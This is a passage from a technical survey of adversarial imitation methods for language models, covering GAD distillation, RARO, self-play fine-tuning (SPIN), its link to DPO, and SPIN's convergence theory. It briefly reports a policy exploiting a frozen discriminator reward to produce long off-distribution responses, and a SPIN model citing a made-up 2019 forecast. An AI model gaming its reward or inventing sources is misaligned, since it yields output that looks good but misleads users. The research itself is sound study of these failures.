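| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.15 | +0.41 | 0.00 |

When the policy matches the demonstrator, every response gets the same reward, so the match is a fixed point of training. The reward then carries no information about quality. The table would look the same if A were a common mistake and B the correct answer. In the last row, the reward for A is negative only because the policy produces A more often than the demonstrator does. Early in training, when the demonstrator is much better than the policy, the reward does tend to favour good responses, because the policy produces them less often than the demonstrator does.

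The structured classifier of Finn and colleagues also outputs one half when the model matches the data, but the reward inside it is then $\log p_{\text{data}}(y)$ plus a constant, which still ranks A above B and B above C. That ranking reflects how common each response is among the demonstrations, so it indicates quality only if the demonstrators give good responses more often than bad ones.

Another problem is that the loss doesn't constrain the reward for a fourth response, D, that never occurs in the demonstrations or the policy's samples, because D appears in no comparison. The formula above doesn't apply to D either, since it requires both probabilities to be positive. A neural network still assigns D some reward by extrapolation, but nothing in training checks whether that reward is right.

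Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, show how a policy can exploit such gaps. They fine-tuned a language model on a stronger model's responses, froze it, and trained a discriminator for two passes over the data to tell the two models' responses apart. They then froze the discriminator and trained the language model with it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the model wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the stronger model's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the model, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A discriminator that keeps learning trains on the model's new samples, so it can learn to score new kinds of behaviour lower.

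### Learning from a stronger model's text

The version that Chi and colleagues recommend, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a smaller "student" model when a stronger "teacher" supplies only text and no probabilities. The standard method in that situation is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, which *SODA* (2026) describes as simple, stable and widely adopted. GAD works as follows:

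1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses for one pass. Over the same data, train a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, to score the teacher's response above the student's.
2. Sample new responses from the student and score them with the discriminator.
3. Update the student with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above their average.
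4. Update the discriminator on the new pairs and return to step 2.

Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher. Another language model scored each response against a reference answer, with 50 meaning equal quality. They report the checkpoint with the best score and an acceptable response length, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Human raters also preferred GAD to fine-tuning, choosing it more than half the time in almost all comparisons and rejecting it less than 30% of the time.

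Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges and tested a change to the discriminator's negatives. Half of each of its batches comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from new responses. This borrows from persistent contrastive divergence the idea of carrying negatives across updates, although the stored responses themselves don't change. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter student on held-out prompts from the same collection:

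| Study and judge | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | 39.1 | 39.5 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |

GAD's advantage over fine-tuning depends heavily on the judge. It was 1.6 points in the original study but only 0.1 and 0.2 with two of the later judges. The pool's advantage over plain GAD is more consistent, appearing in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets and averaging 1.0 to 2.0 points. These comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers.

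The students never came near the fixed point. Over 748 updates, the discriminator in a plain GAD run picked the teacher's response from a new pair 89% of the time on average. With the pool, the average was 90%. If a student had matched the teacher, the discriminator would have been right only 50% of the time. A model of this size probably can't represent GPT-5 Chat's distribution, so the reward kept pushing the student to change, and training stopped only because it reached the end of its schedule.

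The pool would also shift the fixed point for a while if a student matched the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student now does the same, but the pool still contains A and B equally often. The discriminator gets half its negatives from the student and half from the pool, so they are 65% A and 35% B. Its best reward then favours A by 0.77, although the student already produces A as often as it should. The pool covers only the last 16 updates, so this push would fade if the student kept matching the teacher, but it could first make the student produce A too often.

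### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Cai and colleagues use the same kind of game to train models that reason before they answer. If the demonstrations contain only answers, computing the likelihood of an answer requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. Rewarding the final answer avoids this sum. In their method, RARO, one language model is both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to that question, reasons about them, and either says which is the expert's or declares a tie.

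The tie option addresses the vanishing reward. Without it, a critic facing a perfect policy can only guess, which gives the policy random rewards. On the two mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, so a tie gives a higher reward when the answers are indistinguishable. The policy receives 0.6 for every tie, so its reward is constant once it matches the expert. This removes the noise, but the reward still carries no information.

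Their theory also predicts a nearly constant reward. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and the experiments use $\beta = 0.001$, so a reward difference of only 0.007 makes one response 1,000 times as likely relative to another as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In practice, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70% after 150 steps. Cai and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model finished these tests with 41% accuracy on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. Many of the ties therefore probably involved wrong answers, and the critic had mostly stopped separating the two sides well before the policy was as good as the expert.

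RARO nevertheless did much better than fine-tuning on the same answers:

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human original. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Another baseline on this task used no separate critic and repeatedly trained the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own, much as self-play fine-tuning does. It reached 40.4% after one round and fell to 32.2% after three.

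Much of RARO's gain on Countdown comes from reasoning, which the fine-tuned model had not learned to do. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% regardless of how many tokens it could use. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, matched the fine-tuned model at 512 and reached 61.3% at 4,096. The critic made it possible to train this reasoning without an answer checker.

The critic also learned, or kept, some ability to recognise good answers. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath problem 16 times and used the critic to pick one answer through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A critic at the theoretical fixed point could only call ties, so using it to pick answers would not have improved accuracy. But this critic is a language model that can check mathematics, so its skill need not come from the adversarial reward.

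Training cycled, much as it does in the Dirac-GAN, when Cai and colleagues removed the store of all past answers that normally supplies half the critic's comparisons. The critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, which they attribute to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie and learning stopped. Without the store, the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for fine-tuning. On poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated even with the store.

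SPIN has no separate critic that could lag behind or forget. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recasts it as adversarial imitation in which the reward comes from comparing the model with its previous version, and points out that nothing keeps this reward bounded. SPACE, a later variant, returns to noise-contrastive estimation.

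## How does self-play fine-tuning of a language model work?

Self-play fine-tuning further trains a language model on the same demonstrations used for its supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed this method, called SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). They had noticed that a fine-tuned model still wrote worse answers than the demonstrations, even for prompts in its own training set, and SPIN uses that gap as a training signal.

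The name refers to programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who wins each game, whereas SPIN always counts the demonstration as the winner, so it depends entirely on having good demonstrations. *SPACE* (2025) describes SPIN as the seminal method of its kind and lists about ten later papers that build on it.

### The algorithm

SPIN needs a set of prompts with one demonstration each, and a fine-tuned model to start from. An iteration goes as follows:

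1. Freeze a copy of the current model. This copy is the opponent, $p_t$.
2. For each prompt $x$, sample a response $y'$ from the opponent and pair it with the demonstration $y$.
3. Starting from the opponent's parameters, train a new model to score each demonstration above the sampled response.
4. Copy the new model into the opponent's place and return to step 2.

SPIN draws new negatives once per iteration, whereas contrastive divergence draws them for every update. In the main experiment, SPIN used the first set of negatives for about 1,560 updates.

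### From a two-player game to a loss

Chen and colleagues derive the score in step 3 from a game with two players. The new model looks for a score $f(x,y)$ that is high for demonstrations and low for the opponent's responses. Simply maximising the average difference $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$ would let the scores grow forever, so they minimise a logistic loss instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$$

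This loss is large when the sampled response has the higher score, and it flattens out towards zero as the demonstration pulls ahead.

The opponent then has to improve. It looks for a distribution $p$ whose responses score highly, but pays a penalty for moving away from $p_t$:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

Collecting everything under one logarithm turns this into

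$$\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p),\qquad \hat p(y|x)=\frac{p_t(y|x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Only the KL divergence depends on $p$, and its smallest value is zero, so the opponent's best response is $\hat p$.

Computing $\hat p$ directly would require $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. SPIN avoids this by solving the equation for the score:

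$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\hat p(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. If $\hat p$ is itself a language model $p_\theta$, the score is just the log-ratio reward, $\lambda\log\bigl(p_\theta(y|x)/p_t(y|x)\bigr)$. Substituting this into the logistic loss gives the SPIN loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

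Training the score is now the same as training the language model. The model that minimises the loss is already the best response to its own score, so SPIN can use it as the next opponent without a separate round of reinforcement learning.

### The loss for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the opponent gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The demonstration is A, and the opponent happens to generate C. At the start of the iteration, the new model is identical to the opponent. Both rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose some training then changes the probabilities as follows, with $\lambda=0.1$:

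| Response | Opponent | New model | Log of the ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstration) | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.470 | +0.047 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.182 | +0.018 |
| C (sampled) | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.511 | −0.051 |

The demonstration now leads by 0.098, and the loss is 0.645. With $\lambda=1$, the same probabilities would give a lead of 0.98 and a loss of 0.318. The model therefore has to change more to reduce the loss by the same amount when $\lambda$ is small. To reduce the loss to 0.1 with $\lambda=0.1$, training would have to multiply the odds of A against C by about six billion.

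That number is less extreme for real text, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the demonstration by about 6% and lower the probability of each token in the sampled response by a similar amount.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'|x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

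The weight $w$ is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the demonstration's lead. It is 0.5 when the lead is zero and about 0.1 when the loss is 0.1, so training concentrates on the pairs the model does not yet separate.

The first update of a SPIN iteration is on average a supervised fine-tuning step, as in Goodfellow's procedure with a fresh copy of the model, here scaled by $\lambda/2$. SPIN differs from supervised fine-tuning only after that update.

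### Direct preference optimisation

The SPIN loss has the same form as the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train language models on human preferences. They start from the same penalised objective, solve it for the reward in the same way, and use the Bradley–Terry model to turn rewards into preference probabilities. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels there too. They found that the weight in the gradient also matters in DPO, since the language model could degenerate without it.

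DPO uses a fixed reference model in place of SPIN's opponent. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit from NVIDIA, therefore implements SPIN as DPO and replaces the reference model after every iteration. The documentation of verl, another training library, also describes the two losses as equivalent within an iteration.

The important difference between SPIN and DPO is how the preferred response in each pair is chosen. In DPO, a judge compares two responses and says which is better. SPIN always labels the demonstration as preferred, even if the opponent's response is better, as do the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues. Chen and colleagues call SPIN and DPO fundamentally different partly because SPIN repeats its training and also works with other loss functions, but DPO can be repeated too, and they cite work that does so.

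SPIN's pairs are much easier to collect, though, because it needs only the starting model and the existing demonstrations. In Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, people compare two responses sampled from the reference model for each prompt.

### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. Hugging Face had fine-tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chatbot dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same set, using only the first exchange of each dialogue, and ran four iterations, numbered 0 to 3, of two epochs each. The whole run took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, including less than six hours to generate the negatives.

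The experiment differs from the algorithm in that, after iteration 0, Chen and colleagues combined the new negatives with those from the previous iteration, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. The current opponent did not generate the older negatives, so even the first update of a later iteration is no longer plain supervised fine-tuning. Like the stored responses in Ma and colleagues' pool, the older negatives could push the model away from matching the data.

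The Open LLM Leaderboard, then a popular public ranking, combines six tests. ARC asks science questions, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU covers knowledge of many subjects. Winogrande and HellaSwag test common sense. The last column gives the scores of a model that had the same starting point but used DPO on about 62,000 judged pairs:

| Test | Start | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | DPO |
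|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 63.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 55.19 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 72.61 |
| GSM8k | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 33.43 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 84.44 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 58.52 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 61.31 |

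The average rose by 5.02 points, but more than three quarters of that came from gains of 12.2 points on GSM8k and 11.2 on TruthfulQA. Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. The gain on GSM8k is surprising because none of UltraChat's three parts is devoted to mathematics. SPIN probably made the model better at using skills it already had.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.46, then 6.65, then 6.78 over the first three iterations. The last gain, 0.13, is barely larger than the 0.11 difference that Shen and colleagues treat as meaningless on this test.

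The leaderboard gains shrank from 2.66 points in iteration 0 to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached a limit. However, they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes keep the new model closer to its opponent, so they may account for part of the slowdown.

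Later studies found a similar pattern. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies the method to writing spreadsheet formulas, reports that exact matches rose by 2.4 points and then 1.6 points over successive iterations, and levelled off after iteration 3. In the experiments in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), SPIN scored best at the third iteration and then got worse.

### New negatives or more training

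Because each iteration also adds updates, Chen and colleagues tested whether the gains came from longer training alone. They kept training on the negatives from iteration 0 for more epochs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, after which the score stayed roughly level and never reached that of iteration 1.

Training for more epochs on old negatives therefore doesn't replace a new iteration. But the comparison doesn't show that the new negatives are the reason, because iteration 1 also has twice as many pairs and replaces the opponent in the log-ratio reward. Replacing the opponent resets every reward to zero, which returns pairs the model had already separated to full weight. An experiment that replaced the opponent but kept the old negatives would separate these effects.

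### How it compares with judged preferences

SPIN was half a point behind the DPO model on the leaderboard after iteration 0, and 0.8 points ahead after iteration 1. By iteration 3 its lead was 1.85 points, half of which came from GSM8k. Training the final SPIN model for two more epochs with DPO raised the average from 63.16 to 64.05 and TruthfulQA from 54.90 to 60.07. The judged pairs evidently contained useful information that the model had not learned from the demonstrations through SPIN.

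DPO looks stronger on MT-Bench. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe the recipe behind both the starting model and the DPO model. Their preference data come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They paired the response with the highest rating with one of the other three, chosen at random. Their scores, and those of Shen and colleagues, are as follows:

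| Study | Method | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SPIN, three iterations | 5.94 | 6.78 |
| Tunstall and colleagues | DPO | 6.64 | 7.34 |
| Shen and colleagues | DPO | 6.77 | 7.60 |
| Shen and colleagues | SPIN, one iteration from the base model | – | 7.04 |

The first two rows should have nearly the same starting score, since both models are versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, but they differ by 0.70 points, almost as much as SPIN's whole gain. The checkpoints may not be identical, and Chen and colleagues note on their code page that Hugging Face has since changed its settings and the checkpoint. The prompt format could also be a cause. Tunstall and colleagues trained their models on a chat format with markers for each speaker, while Chen and colleagues used a plain template with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". If the starting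 model did badly with the unfamiliar template, some of SPIN's early gain may come from learning the template.

Shen and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied SPIN directly to the Mistral-7B base model for one epoch, using 50,000 prompts and no older negatives. The resulting model scored 0.27 points higher than their supervised model, which scored 6.77. This is only one run, but it suggests that SPIN can work without several iterations or a fine-tuned starting model.

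Tunstall and colleagues also tested whether DPO's rejected responses matter. An extra epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the top-rated responses lowered their model's MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, whereas an epoch of DPO, which compared those responses with lower-rated ones, raised it from 6.64 to 7.00. However, GPT-4 had judged those rejected responses to be worse, while SPIN assumes that its rejected responses are worse.

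### Demonstrations from another language model

OpenAI's models wrote the demonstrations, which came from UltraChat, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data and SPIN as a way to improve without feedback from stronger models. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built UltraChat by connecting two copies of ChatGPT, one to play the user and one to answer. The experiment therefore trained Mistral-7B to prefer ChatGPT's text to its own, much as Chi and colleagues trained a student on the text of GPT-5 Chat. It gives little evidence of how SPIN would do with demonstrations that people wrote.

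One example from Chen and colleagues shows the model imitating ChatGPT, which wrote the demonstrations. Asked how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours', ChatGPT had answered that it had no access to recent data. The starting model instead referred to "the given material", although the prompt contained none. After iteration 2, the model opened with a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed 2019 report that it had no way to look up. Another example shows an improvement. The prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks if they are the same place. The starting model and the model from iteration 0 wrongly said yes, and the later models correctly said no.

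ChatGPT's authorship of UltraChat may also inflate the MT-Bench scores, because GPT-4 is the judge. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, and it could plausibly favour text from a sister model too. Even so, SPIN's gains had nearly stopped with its best score at 6.78, well below its target. Tunstall and colleagues list 7.94 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model they name as UltraChat's author.

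## Does self-play fine-tuning converge to the data distribution?

Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN converges if and only if the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. They rely on two theorems, one about the minimum of the loss and one about the result of a complete iteration, but neither shows that repeated iterations reach the data distribution. With the value of $\lambda$ they used for most of their training, exact iterations would move away from it.

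### When the current model minimises the loss

Theorem 5.2 makes two assumptions. The function $\ell$ must be convex and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero, which is true of the logistic loss. Some setting of the model's parameters must also represent $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Under these assumptions:

- If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, the opponent's parameters are a global minimum of the SPIN loss for every $\lambda\ge 0$.
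- If $p_t\ne p_{\text{data}}$, there is some $\lambda$ for which the opponent's parameters are not a global minimum.

The proof of the first statement uses symmetry. If the opponent matches the data, then a pair with demonstration $y$ and sampled response $y'$ is exactly as likely as the pair with the roles reversed. A new model that gives one of these pairs a lead of $m$ gives the other a lead of $-m$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged model, so no change can lower the loss.

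Once the model matches the data distribution, the choice of $\ell$ determines how strongly the loss penalises moving away from it. With the logistic loss, any change to the model's distribution raises the loss. The theorem also allows the linear loss $\ell(t)=1-t$, for which leads of $m$ and $-m$ cancel exactly. Every model then has the same loss during that iteration, so the loss does not correct the new model if noise changes its distribution.

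For the second statement, Chen and colleagues compare staying at $p_t$ with jumping to $p_{\text{data}}$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the jump lowers the loss by about $\lambda$ times the steepness of $\ell$ at zero times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. When $\lambda$ is large, the jump can raise the loss. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with data probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the opponent gives each a probability of 0.5. With the logistic loss, jumping to the data distribution lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below about 2.03.

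A flexible model can avoid this problem by taking a smaller step toward the data distribution, which lowers the loss for any positive $\lambda$. A more restricted model may have no suitable setting between its current distribution and the data distribution, and then a wrong model can be the global minimum. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that training stops only when the model matches the data distribution, without repeating the condition on $\lambda$.

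Gradient-based training can also stop at parameter settings that are not global minima. In the earlier model where one state has energy $-\theta^2$, SPIN would stay at $\theta=0$, as the other methods do.

Theorem 5.2 therefore shows that a model matching the data distribution is a fixed point of self-play fine-tuning, and it partly settles whether other fixed points exist. It doesn't describe how the model changes from one iteration to the next, so it can't show that training reaches the data distribution.

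### The exact result of one iteration

Theorem 5.4 describes a single step of that path for the logistic loss. As with the separate reward model that Ma and colleagues analysed, the loss is lowest when the reward equals the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}/p_t$ plus a constant. SPIN uses the log-ratio reward, so the best new model satisfies

$$\lambda\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}+c(x)$$

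where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Dividing by $\lambda$ and taking exponentials gives the theorem:

$$p_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The result requires training to find the global minimum of the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, rather than over a finite sample. The model must also be able to represent the distribution on the right-hand side, which equals $p_{\text{data}}$ only when $\lambda=1$, so being able to represent $p_{\text{data}}$ isn't enough when $\lambda\neq1$.

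The lowest possible loss in an iteration does not depend on $\lambda$. In the two-response example it is 0.683, just below the 0.693 at which every iteration starts. If the opponent matches the data, the loss cannot fall below 0.693. A low final loss therefore means that the opponent was easy to distinguish from the data, not that the new model is close to the data.

The formula tends to raise the probability of responses that the opponent produces too rarely and lower the probability of those it produces too often. Chen and colleagues take this as further confirmation that SPIN converges, but when $\lambda$ is small, the probabilities move much too far.

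### Which values of λ converge

The following condition on $\lambda$ is a consequence of Theorem 5.4 that Chen and colleagues do not derive. For any two responses, write $e_t$ for the difference between their log-odds under the model and their log-odds under the data. Taking logarithms in the theorem's formula and subtracting the data's log-odds from both sides gives

$$e_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)e_t$$

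Every exact iteration multiplies the error by the same number. The error shrinks to zero only if that number is between −1 and 1, which means that $\lambda$ must be greater than 1/2. In the two-response example, the probability of A should be 0.6. Starting from 0.5, it changes as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Multiplier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 |
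| 2 | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.575 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.663 | 0.556 | 0.628 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.983 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

With $\lambda=1$, the model matches the data distribution after one round. With larger values, it approaches the data distribution from one side, and with values between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At exactly 1/2, it alternates forever between two wrong distributions. With $\lambda=0.1$, the probability of A jumps to 0.98 and then falls to about $8\times10^{-15}$.

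Overshooting is worse with more than two responses. In the earlier three-response example, the opponent gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the data probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One exact round with $\lambda=0.1$ raises the probability of A to 0.999 and lowers that of B to 0.001, even though the opponent already produced B too rarely. The next round gives nearly all the probability to C, the rarest response in the data.

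Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the first three iterations and 5 for the fourth. Exact minimisation would have multiplied the error by −9 in each of the first three, making it 729 times as large, and then reduced it by a fifth in the fourth. Benchmark scores rose in all four iterations, so the actual training can't have behaved like this. Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ means smaller changes, and recommend raising it for stability as the model approaches the data.

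Li and colleagues prove that, with exact minimisation, each iteration reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model to at most a fraction $1-1/\lambda$ of its previous value. When $\lambda=2$, the divergence at least halves. In the two-response example it falls further, from 0.020 to 0.005. Li and colleagues use this result to describe logistic SPIN as a method that minimises the KL divergence, but their proof requires $\lambda\ge 1$. Their own SPIN experiments used Chen and colleagues' recommended settings, whose initial $\lambda$ is a tenth of the minimum the proof requires.

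Reusing the previous iteration's negatives, as Chen and colleagues did, also changes the formula. If $q$ is the distribution of all the negatives, the exact result becomes proportional to $p_t\,(p_{\text{data}}/q)^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, the first round still takes A to its correct probability of 0.6. But in the second round, half the negatives come from the old model and half from the new one, so only 55% of them are A. The loss is now lowest when A has a probability of 0.65, so training moves the model away from the correct value. In later rounds, A's probability oscillates around 0.6 by smaller amounts. Small oscillations die out only when $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the same threshold as before.

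### Stopping before the minimum

Training with a small $\lambda$ can avoid this overshoot by stopping well before the minimum. If an iteration covers only a fraction $\varphi$ of the distance in log-odds from the opponent to the exact minimum, the error is multiplied by $1-\varphi/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, covering 10% of the distance matches the data distribution exactly, and covering less than 20% reduces the error.

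If the log-odds of A against B is the only parameter in the two-response example, then with $\lambda=0.1$, exact gradients and a step size of 1, training reaches the data distribution after about 85 updates. It needs about 1,900 updates to cover nine tenths of the distance to the minimum, which is at a probability of 0.98. Stopping early can therefore improve the model even if training to the minimum would make it much worse.

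The SPIN loss keeps falling after the model passes the data distribution, from 0.691 at that point to 0.683 at the minimum, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. How close an iteration gets to the data distribution therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues took small steps, with a peak learning rate of at most $5\times10^{-7}$.

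The SPIN gradient is proportional to $\lambda$, so a small value would slow down plain gradient descent. But the experiments use RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size and so largely cancels this factor. A small $\lambda$ therefore does little to slow the model at the start of an iteration, but it still puts the minimum far from the starting point.

A language model also has no single fraction $\varphi$, because the probabilities of different responses change at different speeds. By the time training has corrected the error on one prompt, it may have overshot on another. The theorems don't cover this case. Zeng and colleagues point out that even the supervised fine-tuning loss can't be minimised exactly for models of this kind, and they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

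Overshooting could contribute to the unstable training across iterations that *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* describe, but instability can have other causes.

### One demonstration per prompt

Both theorems average over the data distribution, but SPIN trains on a finite set with one demonstration per prompt. In the two-response example, the data distribution produces A as the demonstration and B as the sample 30% of the time, and the reverse 20% of the time. The reversed pairs keep the model from favouring A too strongly, but a real training set almost never contains them. If a demonstration has 200 tokens and the opponent gives each a probability of 0.5, the chance of sampling it exactly is less than one in $10^{60}$.

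Without reversed pairs, the loss for a prompt is $\ell(m)$, where $m$ is the demonstration's lead over the sampled response. Increasing the lead always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. So if a model is flexible enough to adjust each prompt separately, no finite setting of its parameters minimises the loss. Training can always lower it further by making the sampled response less probable relative to the demonstration.

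Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem, because a flexible model would give all its probability to the demonstration. But its loss still determines which distribution training approaches. The SPIN loss does not, because it approaches zero whenever the ratio of the sampled response's probability to the demonstration's approaches zero, however the remaining probability is divided between the demonstration and responses outside the pair.

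On a finite training set, even a perfect model is generally not a fixed point. If the opponent matches the data exactly, the demonstration and the sampled response for each prompt are two draws from the same distribution. The average gradient over the whole distribution is then zero, as Theorem 5.2 requires, but the average over 50,000 particular pairs usually is not. A sufficiently flexible model can reduce the loss towards zero by memorising which response in each pair is the demonstration. New negatives in the next iteration don't remove this effect, because the demonstrations stay the same.

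Language models share parameters across prompts, which limits such memorisation. Changing the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts, so similar prompts act partly as repeated draws. With many prompts and few updates, training may therefore follow the average loss fairly closely. The theorems do not establish how many prompts or how few updates this requires.

Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that SPIN can separate nearly all its pairs. When they trained with the SPIN loss, the size of the gradient started near $10^4$ and quickly fell to about $10^{-4}$, which they present as a sign of unstable optimisation. A gradient this small more likely means that the demonstrations lead by so much that the weights are close to zero than that the model has reached the data distribution. At a match, the pairs would still have their full weight of 0.5, and their gradients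 would cancel only on average, leaving noise in every batch. If the weights alone account for the fall, the typical lead is about 19, which at $\lambda=0.1$ corresponds to a difference of about 190 between the two log-ratios.

### A guarantee for the average model

Li and colleagues also prove a convergence result for self-play as adversarial imitation. For a reward $r$ and a model $\pi$, the value of the game is the average lead of the demonstrations over the model's responses:

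$$J(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\Bigr]$$

Each round updates the reward to increase $J$, with a penalty for moving far from the previous reward. The model then takes the same KL-penalised step as the opponent in SPIN's derivation. SPIN has no separate penalty on changes in the reward.

After $K$ rounds, Li and colleagues average all the rewards to get $\bar r$ and all the models to get $\bar\pi$. The averaged model answers a prompt by picking one of the $K$ models at random and sampling from it. Their measure of convergence is the duality gap:

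$$\max_{r}J(\bar\pi,r)-\min_{\pi}J(\pi,\bar r)$$

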